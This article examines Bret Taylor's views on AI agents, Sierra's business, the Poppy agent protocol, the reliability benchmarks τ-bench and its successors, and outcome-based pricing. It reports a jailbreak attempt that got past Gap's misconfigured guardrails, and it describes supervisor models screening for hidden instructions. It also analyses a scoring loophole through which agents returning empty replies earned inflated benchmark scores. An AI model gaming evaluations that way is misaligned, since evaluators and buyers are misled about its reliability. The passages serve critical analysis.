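# Bret Taylor on AI agents, Sierra and the future of software

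## Who is Bret Taylor, and why does he expect AI agents to replace websites and apps?

Bret Taylor is an American software engineer and executive. He runs Sierra, which builds AI agents for other businesses, and chairs the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He began his career at Google, where he co-created Google Maps. According to Twilio's *Bret Taylor*, a short biography, he joined Facebook when it acquired his social network, FriendFeed, and served as its chief technology officer. Salesforce, which sells software to businesses, bought his next company, Quip, in 2016, and he later became Salesforce's co-chief executive.

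Taylor founded Sierra with Clay Bavor, a former Google executive, and the company launched in February 2024. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to hold a conversation, choose steps and take actions in other systems, such as issuing a refund. Sierra makes company agents, which businesses run to deal with their customers. These agents answer customers' calls and messages and, when they can, complete requests without a human.

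In November 2026, Sierra was raising $1.75 billion at a $30 billion valuation, almost double its valuation in May (Stanciuc, *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents*, 2026). Sierra says that its annual recurring revenue (current contract revenue expressed as a yearly rate) is over $400 million and that almost half of the Fortune 50 are customers. Taylor has a large financial interest in his own forecast because Sierra sells more when more companies believe they need an agent.

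### From the website to the agent

Taylor laid out his case to startup founders in May 2025, in *How AI is Reinventing Software Business Models* from Sequoia Capital, one of Sierra's investors. He began by saying that twenty years ago a company's main digital presence was its website, and companies cared about their listing in Yahoo's directory. Social media profiles and mobile apps came next, so a large company now has many digital points of contact with its customers.

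Taylor's next argument is that agents take less effort to use. A website or an app keeps its functions behind menus, and the customer has to work out which menu holds the one she wants. With an agent, she can describe the problem in a sentence. Taylor's examples come from two of Sierra's customers, ADT and SiriusXM. Someone with an ADT home security system may have an alarm that is going off, or one that is broken. A SiriusXM subscriber may want a better price because a promotional period has run out. On a website, customers would have to find a different page for each of these problems.

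From this he concludes that every company will need a single agent, with its brand at the top, for the whole customer experience. He again compares the agent to a website, which he argues most people now see as an expression of the business rather than a piece of technology. He expects them to see the agent the same way. He and Bavor call this idea the "digital front door", and in Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) they say they founded the company on it.

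Taylor thinks companies will buy such agents rather than license a model and build their own, because software needs maintenance. He said many large enterprises licensed models in the excitement after ChatGPT and got a lot of proofs of concept without much value, because software, like a lawn, needs somebody to tend it. He expects a handful of companies to supply the models at fairly low margins, while buyers purchase finished agents that each do a particular job. That outcome would favor Sierra, the agent company he runs, over OpenAI, the model supplier whose board he chairs.

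Taylor told the founders that in five years "the vast majority of digital interactions will happen via an agent." Counting from May 2025, that means the spring of 2030. He called this a hypothesis, and he didn't predict that websites would vanish. He compared the change to the arrival of the touchscreen beside the keyboard, where the new interface "never replaces, but it certainly sort of displaces" the old one.

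Taylor gave no figure for the share of interactions that agents handle today and didn't define which interactions count. If a customer's own assistant clicks through an airline's ordinary website, that interaction has happened via an agent, even though the airline hasn't bought one. The forecast could therefore come true even if Taylor is wrong that each company needs its own agent.

In April 2026 he extended the argument to workplace software. TechCrunch's *Sierra’s Bret Taylor says the era of clicking buttons is over* (2026) covered the launch of Ghostwriter, a Sierra agent that builds other agents from a plain-language description. At the HumanX conference in San Francisco, Taylor gave the example of Workday, a personnel system that many employees open only when they join a company or enrol for benefits. They never use it often enough to learn it, so they have to hunt through screens each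 time. He expects them to type what they want instead.

Workday suits Taylor's argument, perhaps too well, because employees use it rarely, and rarely used menus are the hardest to navigate. Someone who works in the same program all day has already learned it, and clicking is quicker for her than asking an agent. But Taylor also expects agents to replace dashboards and forms, according to Sierra's *Is AI Killing Software?*, a summary of a podcast interview with him. Agents may well replace forms, but a dashboard shows twenty numbers to a person who hasn't yet thought of a question, and a conversation is a poor substitute for that. The argument is strongest in the market where Sierra sells, because customers mostly deal with an insurer or an alarm company about as often as employees deal with Workday.

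### When the customer sends an agent too

In his 2025 talk, Taylor described only one agent, the company's. A year and a half later, there may also be a personal agent, which acts for one person when dealing with many businesses. Meta released one, Muse, on September 8, 2026, and it reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps. Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. Meta's examples, according to PPC Land, include selling a car for more and lowering a bill. OpenAI responded at the end of September with Dots, its own always-on agents, though the voice commands failed during the live demonstration, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026).

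If the SiriusXM subscriber tells Muse to get her bill down, Muse deals with SiriusXM, and she never hears the agent that the company has tailored to its brand. That agent may still do the work, but it is no longer a front door in Taylor's sense, because the customer doesn't deal with it directly.

When Sierra announced a new version of its platform, it predicted that soon "everyone will have a personal agent", and that a company's agent would also have to be available through products like ChatGPT and Gemini. It built a feature for that purpose when OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside apps. In *Publish your agent to ChatGPT*, Sierra explained that businesses want a direct, lasting relationship with their customers and also want to reach them in the products they already use. These goals conflict, because a company that reaches its customers inside ChatGPT does so on a platform OpenAI controls.

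Sierra's larger response is the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", an open standard it announced with Meta on October 6, 2026. Poppy sets out how personal agents find companies, sign in to them and act there. Without such a standard, usually either the company blocks the agent, or the agent signs in as the customer and can do anything the customer can. Companies then put effort into detecting agents, and agent makers put effort into avoiding detection.

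*An open protocol for every company and every personal agent*, on the Personal Agent Protocol's own site, illustrates a visit with a fictional case. A customer tells her personal agent, Atlas, that her Manzanita jacket keeps the rain out but isn't warm enough, and asks to return it.

In the first step, discovery, Atlas fetches poppy.json, a small file that Manzanita publishes at a fixed place on its website. The file identifies the company, gives the address of its sign-in server and lists the routes an agent can use, which may include APIs (interfaces made for software), ordinary web pages or a conversation with Manzanita's own agent. Atlas also checks that the sign-in server lists Manzanita's domain, which guards against a file that points customers to somebody else's server.

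The next step is guest access, which lets an agent check stock or ask about a returns policy without signing in, according to poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker of the standard. Atlas can therefore ask Manzanita's agent about returns and warmer jackets before identifying the jacket's owner. Each side states whether a person or an AI is speaking.

The customer signs in only when Manzanita needs to see the order. She does this on Manzanita's own page through OAuth, a widely used standard that gives an outside program revocable access without her password. A company can also let the agent sign in with her email and password.

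Last, she decides how much Atlas may do. The October draft offered read access, to view the account, and write access, to change things in it. Version 1.0 allows finer choices. Its sample file has separate permissions for seeing orders, returning or exchanging items, and changing saved addresses, and it marks which ones allow irreversible changes. She could let Atlas return the jacket but not change her saved addresses. The pass then works across the company's APIs, website and agent until she or the company revokes it.

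Sierra released version 1.0 on November 13, five weeks after the first draft. In *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*, Lane (2026) counted four drafts in a month. As Lane's title suggests, the standard spread through platforms. Every Shopify store now publishes a Poppy file automatically, and Muse looks for one at every site it visits, according to PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a detailed account on a Korean developers' forum. More than 100 companies have signed up as design partners.

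Working deployments lag behind those numbers. When PyTorchKR checked on November 17, the files at three Shopify stores and at Mercury, a financial technology company, still followed version 0.4. That version is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent built only for 1.0 couldn't have used them. Mercury lets personal agents check balances, sort spending and request transfers, which go out only after the account's usual approvals. Agents can look up fares and bookings at Turkish Airlines, but completing a purchase inside the conversation is still in development. Sierra also named Synchrony, a consumer lender, among the adopters, although it described Synchrony in its announcement as "exploring" uses. The partner count covers places an agent could visit and doesn't measure how many customers have sent one.

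Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI were not in the group that announced Poppy in October. OpenAI's and Visa's logos have since appeared among the partners displayed with version 1.0, but that is much weaker than a commitment that Dots will use the protocol. Several of these companies also back their own standards. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) sorts the standards by function. Visa and Cloudflare's protocol proves which agent is calling, and Poppy establishes which customer sent it and what it may do. Standards from Anthropic and Google carry the requests, and others, from Google and from OpenAI with Stripe, handle the cart and payment.

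These standards overlap in practice. Decagon, which also sells customer service agents, launched a competing consent standard on the same day as Poppy, and that work now feeds into Poppy's working group. Stripe and Shopify had already joined Visa's protocol when they backed Sierra's, as Dina pointed out in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (2026). Joining requires little commitment, and a company that joins every standard hasn't chosen one over the others.

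### What agents have displaced so far

Much of the work that Sierra reports has little to do with websites. In November 2026 Guardian Life, a US insurer, signed a multi-year agreement under which Sierra's agents will handle roughly a million calls a year from people verifying dental benefits. The agents will also handle payments and tell callers the status of their claims. Dina (2026), in *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents*, noted that Guardian had shared no targets or financial terms. Taylor was comparing touchscreens with keyboards when he made his forecast, but here the agents replace a phone queue. They could take over a million calls without reducing visits to Guardian's website.

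Some of Sierra's other work fits more closely with Taylor's prediction that agents will replace websites and apps. Sierra says its customers pay it for originated loans and newly onboarded drivers, which companies often handle through online forms. The $400 million revenue figure shows that companies will pay for agents, but it doesn't separate revenue from replacing web pages from revenue from replacing call centres.

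On the day of the Guardian announcement, Sierra also said it was buying Anon, a startup whose technology lets agents navigate websites, sign in and fill out forms as people do. Anon co-founder Mason (2026) wrote in *Sierra acquires Anon* that most of what people do online is on sites that require a login and have no API. He described the purchase as a way for Sierra's agents to finish long jobs that involve several of these sites, such as getting prior authorization for a healthcare procedure.

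This fits quite well with the careful version of Taylor's forecast, in which the website stays but the customer stops looking at it. It fits less well with the idea that every company needs an agent. Mason says the best browser agents now outperform people on many real-world tasks. If so, a personal agent can use the same technique on a company that has never bought anything from Sierra. Poppy, a standard Sierra helped write, also allows for this. A company can join with only its website or APIs, and the company agent, which Sierra sells, is optional.

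Sierra's results are also weak evidence of what customers prefer, because companies decide whether to use its agents. A person who calls Guardian about a dental claim doesn't choose who answers. The rise of Muse is better evidence of demand, since people installed it themselves, but people who want an assistant to book travel may not want to argue with an agent about a rejected claim.

If Taylor is right and agents come to handle most of the traffic, companies may not like the result. In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, Neely (2026) approves of the design and prefers one open standard to a dozen private ones, but he worries about who will profit. Once agents can compare offers across providers in seconds, he argues, brand, loyalty and upselling will matter less, and a business "risks becoming a fulfilment endpoint while the agent owns the customer relationship." Whoever can see sessions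 across many businesses also learns patterns of demand that no single business sees, and can use them to target advertising and charge different people different prices. Neely expects the money to go to those who run discovery and set the default permissions around the standard, and he asks who will be liable when an agent gets something wrong.

Sierra's answer is to let each company decide, through Poppy, which personal agents to admit, how customers sign in, and whether an agent may only view information or also change it. A hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the guest signs in, and require the guest's approval for a booking. The company also sees each session across its website, APIs and agent, so it still learns something about its customers.

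That deals with intrusion better than it deals with comparison, because an agent can compare public prices before it signs in anywhere. If a company refuses to admit the agent, it buys from a competitor that does. Being able to refuse agents matters most to a business whose customers can't easily leave, such as an insurer halfway through a claim or an airline that has already sold the ticket. It is of little use to a shop selling the same jacket as ten others, and a branded agent probably wouldn't help that shop much either.

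## How does he propose to make customer service agents reliable, and how reliable are they?

Taylor wants companies to let an agent speak for them and handle their money. If the agent misstates a policy, the company may have to honour what it said, and if it refunds the wrong order, the company has already paid out the money.

Air Canada lost a small case in 2024 over a wrong answer from its chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It held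 the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

In a 2024 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Sierra Co-Founder Clay Bavor on Making Customer-Facing AI Agents Delightful*, Bavor used the case as a warning about made-up policies. According to Sacra's *Sierra Jailbreak Exposes Guardrail Failures*, an attacker has since tried to manipulate more than a dozen of Sierra's own agents and succeeded only at Gap, where the guardrails had a configuration error.

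### Following one refund

Older chatbots can only follow a script written in advance. Sierra's *Defense in depth in the age of agents* explains that the company instead gives its agents goals and guardrails, and lets them choose their own steps. A guardrail is a rule or check that limits what the agent may say or do. Some guardrails are ordinary code, which gives the same result every time. Others are probabilistic because they rely on a language model's judgement. They usually work, but the same message can get different results on different tries.

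Suppose a customer writes to a shoe shop 38 days after buying boots and asks for her money back. The shop advertises a 30-day return window, but its staff allow 45 days to anyone who has bought from them before. Bavor says Sierra often finds unwritten exceptions like this when it asks how a business really works.

A supervisor model, which checks the main model's work, first screens the customer's message for attacks, such as hidden instructions or false claims to be the agent's boss. The main model then identifies what the customer wants. Both steps are probabilistic.

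Sierra can withhold the tools that change an account, such as the one for issuing refunds, until the customer has proved who she is. This rule is fixed. Until then the agent has no refund tool, so she can't persuade it to issue a refund.

Once she has signed in, the agent fetches her order. The lookup is ordinary code and returns whatever the shop's records contain, but the model has to specify the right order. Bavor said an early Sierra prototype jumped from the start of a five-step returns process to the end and requested a return with an invented customer name and order number.

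The next rule is the return window. If the shop has put it into code, the program compares two dates, checks for an earlier purchase and answers yes or no. On day 38 it approves a refund for a returning customer but not for a new one, and on day 50 it refuses both, regardless of how the model assesses the customer's story. Code also helps to keep the 45-day exception private. Bavor worried that a clever customer might coax the unwritten policy out of an agent. He didn't explain how Sierra prevents this, but a model can't reveal the policy if it receives only a yes or no.

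Say she is a new customer, so the answer is no. The model drafts a reply from the shop's help articles and written policies. A supervisor model reviews the draft and can block it, rewrite it or prompt the agent to try again. A fixed check then scans the text for sensitive data, such as payment details, before she sees it. If she replies that the boots fell apart on the first walk, the agent may need to escalate the conversation to a person.

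The code in this example can stop every refund after day 45, but it can't stop the agent from telling the customer that the shop makes exceptions for bereavement. Air Canada's chatbot made that sort of mistake, and a limit on refunds would not have prevented it. Only the probabilistic layers can catch a false statement, unless the company has foreseen it and written a check for it.

### Can one model check another?

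Sierra justifies its supervisor models with Bavor's 2024 claim that language models are "better at detecting errors in their own output" than at avoiding them. He compared this to proofreading a quickly written email. He also said that a model reads more critically when it is told to act as a supervisor. Axios' *These tech executives want to support AI agents with more AI* (2024) reported that Bavor repeated the idea on stage with Taylor that December, saying that "the solution to many problems with AI is more AI".

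A supervisor helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent gets 10 replies in 100 wrong and the supervisor misses one error in ten. If they fail for unrelated reasons, one bad reply in 100 reaches a customer. If the errors come from both misreading the warranty in the same way, nearly all ten bad replies reach customers. Sierra concedes that supervisors "share some of the limitations they're built to detect", and it gives no figure for how many errors they catch.

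Using different models for the agent and its supervisor should make them less likely to make the same mistakes. In *Constellation of models*, Sierra says it builds agents from more than 15 models, some of them its own. A single turn of a conversation may use 10 to 15, according to ZenML's *Building production grade customer experience agents at enterprise scale*. But Sierra mostly gives other reasons for mixing models. A quick model suits a phone call, a slower one copes better with a long policy, and a third may have the right tone. If one supplier's service fails, Sierra can switch to an equivalent model from another. The supervisor and the agent may still share blind spots, since models from rival companies can misread an ambiguous policy in the same way.

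### Tests before launch and checks afterwards

Because the agent's behaviour varies, Sierra tests it before release on simulated conversations in which a model plays the customer. The company's own experts also try to break the agent. By 2025 Sierra could run thousands of these scenarios in parallel, according to ZenML's *Building Production AI Agents with Advanced Testing, Voice Architecture, and Multi-Model Orchestration* (2025). When somebody corrects a mistake, such as a misread warranty, Sierra turns that conversation into a permanent test. These tests can catch problems when Sierra switches to a newer model, which may be better overall but still break something that used to work.

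After launch, automatic monitors look for behaviour that the earlier checks missed. People also review a sample of conversations. Bavor said Sierra picks ones that are likely to contain problems, since a team learns little from reading a hundred good ones. That should work well when customers get angry, but it may miss a customer who gets a confident wrong answer, says thank you and leaves, as Moffatt might have done.

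Sierra now hands much of this work to AI as well. Ghostwriter, its agent for building agents, also tests them and reviews their conversations. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Sierra's own researchers (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents could build customer service agents from the sort of records a business keeps, including spreadsheets, old emails and call recordings. In some tasks the records were incomplete, so the coding agents also had to question a simulated client. The best, Claude Opus 5 working in Claude Code, produced agents that passed only 23.9% of the test conversations, compared with 82.2% for agents written by experts.

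One cause was that the AI builders wrote their own tests, so a builder that misunderstood a rule put the same mistake in the test. They also searched the records by keyword when they needed to read them, and they asked the client very few questions. The study didn't test Ghostwriter, which works alongside Sierra's staff and customers, but it suggests that someone who knows the business should write at least some of the tests.

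### What τ-bench measures

Sierra's researchers published τ-bench in June 2024, and it became a common way to compare models on customer service work. "Tau" stands for tool, agent and user. In each test, an agent talks with a simulated customer, played by a second model with hidden instructions. The agent gets a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. The original version had 115 tasks set at an online shop and 50 at an airline.

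*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a customer who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. If the shop will do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to be told both amounts. The correct outcome is to return only the bottle. At the end, a program compares the shop's database with the correct version and looks for the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64, in the agent's messages, but it doesn't otherwise check the wording.

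This makes scoring quick and objective, but it misses some violations of the shop's policy. For example, an agent that returns the bottle without asking the customer to confirm still passes.

A company also needs to know whether an agent will succeed every time. For this the researchers introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts. They run each task n times, count the successes c, and work out what share of the possible groups of k runs contains no failure:

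pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds eight times out of eight is 0.9^8, or about 43%. So if eight customers make the same request, the agent will fail at least one of them more often than not.

In 2024 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on a single attempt. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. Bavor explained this figure by saying that 0.61 to the eighth power is about 25%, but it is about 2%. The measured score was much higher than 2% because tasks differ in difficulty. A model that always completes half the tasks and completes the others 22% of the time averages 61%, but it completes about half of all the tasks eight times in a row. Failures that cluster in certain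 kinds of request are fairly good news for a company, because it can more easily find those requests and pass them to a person.

Yao and colleagues read 36 of GPT-4o's failures. In just over half, the agent gave wrong information or entered a wrong detail into a tool, for instance by picking the wrong lamp from a large stock. In a quarter it made the wrong decision under the policy, and in most of the rest it finished only part of the job. When the researchers removed the policy document, the shop score fell by only about four points, which suggests that the model had relied largely on common sense. The airline score fell from 33% to 11%, because common sense is not enough to work out an airline's baggage rules.

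### Harder tests and later scores

In the first version the customer could only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added phone company tasks in which the customer also has to act, for example by turning off airplane mode or restarting the handset. GPT-4.1 passed 34% of these tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. Talking the customer through the repair was a large part of the difficulty. When the researchers let the agent carry out every step itself, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher and another model, o4-mini, scored 25 points higher.

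The simulated customers made mistakes too. People who checked the transcripts found at least one customer error in 40% of the shop conversations and 47% of the airline ones. The error made the task impossible in about one conversation in eight, so some of the failures weren't the agent's fault.

Other flaws pushed scores up. In some airline tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should leave the database unchanged. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) showed that an agent returning only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks this way, more than GPT-4o did.

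Sierra released a revised version in March 2026. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, it corrected wrong answers, clarified ambiguous tasks and tightened the scoring, with help from an Amazon audit and fixes from Anthropic. Sierra didn't mention the empty-reply problem there, and a different form of it turned up that October. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found that the software treated an empty reply as a technical fault, retried it and, if the fault persisted, left that run out of the average. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks by this method, but 28.7% when the researchers counted its empty replies as failures.

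Strong models barely depend on this loophole. With empty replies counted as failures, the best scores that Yano and colleagues reported on the English tests were 87% for the airline, 89% for the shop and 98.5% for the phone company. These scores are probably too low, because about a tenth of the airline and shop tasks are still invalid. In some, the customer has several payment cards and never says which to use, so the agent passes or fails by luck. On the airline tasks that needed no repair, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 95%. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a leaderboard from Princeton University, applies a stricter standard to the original airline tasks and excludes 24 of the 50. Its best agent passed 83% of the rest.

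Models have come close to solving the original tests, although a model that passes 95% of attempts would still pass eight in a row only about two-thirds of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. Sierra has moved on to harder tests. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank with 698 internal documents, where an agent has to find the relevant rules and discover which tools exist. An average task draws on almost 19 documents. In March 2026 the best model passed 25.5% of tasks on one attempt, and no model passed more than 13.4% of tasks four times in a row. When the researchers gave the models exactly the right documents, the best score was still only about 40%, so search was only part of the difficulty.

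ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026) recorded that the best banking score had risen to 37.4% by May, with GPT-5.5. That figure is more than six months old and probably understates what a well-built agent can do. Banking supplied 35 of the 53 building tasks in the τ^τ-Bench study, so the experts' agents could hardly have averaged 82% without doing well on banking. The test conversations differ, so the scores can't be compared directly, but the gap between 24% and 82% supports Bavor's view that reliability depends largely on the engineering around the model, which is also what Sierra sells.

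Voice is harder still, and it matters a great deal to Sierra. Bavor says around 80% of customer service inquiries arrive by phone. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) gave voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI the same 278 shop, airline and phone company tasks that text models face. GPT-5 passed 85% of the tasks in text. The voice models passed 31% to 51% with clear audio, and 26% to 38% with accents, background noise and interruptions. Often the agent misheard one letter of a name or email address, couldn't confirm who was calling and got no further. Accents reduced the performance of xAI's model by more than a third from its clear-audio level but hardly affected Google's, so a company's choice of model may determine which of its customers get good service.

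### What resolution rates leave out

All these papers test models in fairly simple set-ups, not the agents Sierra sells, which have supervisors, fixed guards and months of corrections. The public evidence on Sierra's agents comes mainly from Sierra and its customers. It is usually a resolution rate, which is the share of requests that the agent completes without a human, as the contract defines it. In 2024 Bavor reported a rate above 70% at one company and customer ratings of about 4.5 out of 5.

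That 70% isn't comparable to a τ-bench score. Researchers choose benchmark tasks to be difficult, while a company's real traffic includes many easy requests, such as asking where a parcel is. A company can also raise its rate by sending the agent only the easy ones.

A high resolution rate doesn't show that the answers were right, either. Moffatt's conversation with the Air Canada chatbot could easily have counted as a resolution, since it ended with a clear answer and no human involved. The error emerged only when the airline refused to pay. Sierra earns its fee when a case counts as resolved, so it could be paid for a wrong answer unless the contract lets the client company reverse a resolution that later proves wrong.

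Customer ratings have the same weakness if people give them before they discover a mistake. Bavor said Sierra's agents sometimes got higher ratings than human staff, but he acknowledged that the comparison was unfair to the humans, who get the hardest cases and the angriest customers.

Nobody outside Sierra and its customers appears to have published an error rate for its deployed agents. To measure one, an auditor would need to compare what the agent said and did in a random sample of finished conversations, including those that seemed to go well, with the company's policies and records.

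Taylor doesn't appear to have said how much error a company should accept, at least not as a number. Bavor assumes that an agent will sometimes make mistakes, and he emphasizes noticing and correcting them. He also points out that human service is far from perfect. He had heard about a call-centre worker who kept getting terrible ratings in roughly a third of conversations because the worker was meowing at those callers.

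Human staff are the right comparison, but making it requires error rates for both on the same requests, and none of the τ-bench results above includes a score for people. A clerk who misreads the warranty misleads only her own callers, whereas an agent that misreads it may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks until somebody notices. The correction then reaches every customer at once, which no call centre can manage by retraining its staff. A company comparing the two would therefore need to know how long its agent's mistakes last as well as how often they happen.

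## Why does he want software to be paid for by results, and does the model hold up?

An agent costs money to run even when it fails, and Taylor thinks the company that sells it should cover that cost. Under outcome-based pricing, the customer pays only when the software achieves a result both sides agreed on beforehand.

Taylor sees paying for results as the next step in the history of software. People used to buy a program in a box, with a permanent licence to use it. Once software moved into the browser, every customer had the same version. Taylor told the founders at Sequoia Capital that vendors then needed a new way to fund development. They settled on subscriptions, usually with a fixed fee for each person who may use the program (a "seat"). Customers paid for seats whether or not anyone used them, and Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* uses the industry's name for unused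 seats, "shelfware". Amazon's cloud business and the data company Snowflake later charged for usage, such as computing time. Taylor argues that software can now finish a job by itself, so customers can pay for the job, much as they pay a salesperson's commission.

### What Sierra charges for

Sierra typically charges a pre-negotiated rate for each case its agent resolves without a human. Taylor says escalations to a person are free, though according to Sierra's own page there is no charge "in most cases". Other outcomes can also earn a fee, such as persuading a subscriber not to cancel or selling her a bigger plan. Some work has no obvious outcome, such as greeting callers and routing them to the right department. For that, Sierra may charge for each conversation instead, or combine the two methods.

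Taylor's case for outcome-based pricing rests on incentives. In Cheeky Pint's *Bret Taylor of Sierra on AI agents, outcome-based pricing* (2026), a March interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison, he argued that the number of tokens an agent uses is a poor measure of the agent's value. He recalled a story about an Apple engineer whose manager wanted a daily count of lines of code. The engineer had just shortened a program by tidying it up, so he reported a negative number. Because Sierra charges for results, it bears the cost when its agents waste tokens. *AI Agents and Consulting Service Pricing* (2026) similarly warns that paying consultants for inputs invites padding when clients can't see what the work really costs. Companies that buy AI agents have a similar problem, since few know how many tokens a refund should take.

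He also expects vendors to stay involved after the sale. In a traditional project, the vendor sells the software, another firm spends six months or a year installing it, and everyone blames everyone else if it fails. A vendor that earns nothing until cases get resolved has a good reason to help install the software.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a company receives 100,000 customer contacts a month and sends them all to an AI agent first. Each contact costs the agent's vendor 10 cents, whether or not the agent resolves it. Staff handle the contacts the agent doesn't resolve, and each can handle 500 a month. The vendor could charge $200 a month per staff seat, 50 cents per conversation or $1 per resolution.

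| Pricing model | Customer pays, 40% resolved | Vendor earns after running costs | Customer pays, 70% resolved | Vendor earns after running costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat | $24,000 (120 seats) | $14,000 | $12,000 (60 seats) | $2,000 |
| Usage | $50,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Outcome | $40,000 | $30,000 | $70,000 | $60,000 |

Under seat pricing, the better agent halves the vendor's revenue and wipes out most of its profit. Intercom, which sells customer service software, anticipated this problem when it launched its agent, Fin, in 2023. A client with 1,000 support staff might eventually need only 200, according to Stripe, so Intercom would have earned less as Fin became more useful. Usage pricing avoids that loss but earns the vendor nothing extra for a better agent, so only outcome pricing directly rewards the improvement.

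The customer gains too. If a case costs $5 in staff time, the better agent saves the customer $150,000 a month and adds only $30,000 to the vendor's bill. The real saving would be smaller, because the agent handles the easier cases and leaves the hard ones to staff.

The two pricing models cost the same at a resolution rate of 50%, but at 70% the customer would pay $20,000 less under usage pricing. Outcome pricing is a kind of insurance against a bad agent, and a buyer who already trusts the agent may not want to pay for it. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom's head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, recalled that customers in early 2023 hesitated to pay for something that might not work. That worry should fade as agents improve. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that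 Sierra's competitor Decagon already says the vast majority of its customers choose to pay per conversation.

### Why he thinks older companies will struggle

Taylor told the founders that closing a technology gap is "hard, but not impossible", while changing a business model is "really hard". He pointed to Microsoft's awkward move from Windows to cloud computing and to a "graveyard of CEOs" who lost their jobs attempting such changes. A seat-based vendor has to trade existing revenue for revenue that depends on the agent working, and Taylor thinks stock market investors are too impatient for that.

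Intercom is a partial counterexample. It had built its sales teams and forecasts around seats, as it explained in Built In's *In an AI-Driven Economy, What Are Customers Actually Paying For?*, but it still sold Fin by outcome. However, it kept its existing subscription business and used outcome pricing for the new product, which is a much easier change than the one Taylor described. Salesforce got around the problem differently, by agreeing in June 2026 to buy Intercom, by then renamed Fin, for about $3.6 billion.

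Investors may also be less of an obstacle than Taylor suggests. *The AI monetization debate shifts again* (Poyar, 2026) describes a survey in which only 15% of respondents thought investors preferred flat or seat-based subscriptions.

The pricing argument also supports Taylor's view of where the money in AI will go. He expects few model makers to survive because building models takes so much capital. Toolmakers such as Databricks and Snowflake sit between the model makers and the companies that sell finished agents. They can grow large, but they are at risk because the model makers may offer the same tools. He thinks the biggest opportunity is in agents, such as the ones Harvey makes for lawyers.

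Taylor wants software to be paid for by results because he thinks software that makes lawyers more productive has a fairly small market, while an agent that completes an antitrust review can compete for the money clients now spend on lawyers. In 2025 he valued the leading business software companies, such as Salesforce and SAP, at $200 billion to $300 billion each. He expects agents to produce the first trillion-dollar company in applied enterprise software.

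### The fall in software shares

By early 2026, investors were worried about the whole software industry. Collison said its market value had fallen by 20–30% in about three months. Taylor said on Cheeky Pint that the fall was rational but "a bit overblown".

Taylor explained that investors treat subscription revenue like an annuity, a payment that arrives every year. If they can no longer count on it two or three years from now, the company is worth less today, even if no customer has left. He thought software companies as a group would probably be worth less in ten years, but he didn't think every one would be.

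Taylor doubted that many customers would use AI to write their own replacements for the software they buy. Much of a software company's value lies in its sales force, its work on compliance and its reputation with cautious buyers. He saw a bigger threat to systems of record, the central databases that other business software has to connect to. A company may value an agent that brings in more sales leads above the database of names the agent draws on. He expects accounting ledgers to last because their data is the product. Software that staff mainly use to get work done is more vulnerable.

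He also discussed the move from systems of record to agents with Jack Altman on the Uncapped podcast, according to Sierra's *Bret Taylor on AI and the Future of Software*. On the Big Technology podcast, he predicted that agents will replace dashboards and forms. That prediction points to the same weakness, because companies buy seats so that their staff can use those screens.

Collison then asked whether Sierra was "short AGI", meaning that it would lose its purpose if general-purpose models became good enough. Taylor said he didn't know. He repeated his view that companies prefer finished agents to models, and added that agents and models have different buyers within a company.

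That answer has since become harder to defend, because OpenAI, whose board Taylor chairs, now sells the same kind of work as Sierra on similar terms. By October 2026 it had begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes tasks such as customer support conversations, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*.

### Who decides that a case is resolved?

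Sierra replies that it agrees on clear criteria for each outcome with the client before they start. Those contracts are private, but Fin publishes its rules, which show how much depends on how an outcome is defined.

Fin charges $0.99 when a customer confirms that an answer helped, or when she leaves without asking for more. It counts 24 hours of silence as success, so the client pays for a customer who gave up in frustration, unless Fin detected this and passed her to a person. If she comes back to the same conversation, Fin removes the charge. The rules don't mention a refund if she phones instead or cancels her account. For phone calls, Intercom counts an outcome when the caller asks a question, receives at least one answer and the call ends, so a caller who hangs up because of a bad answer can also count.

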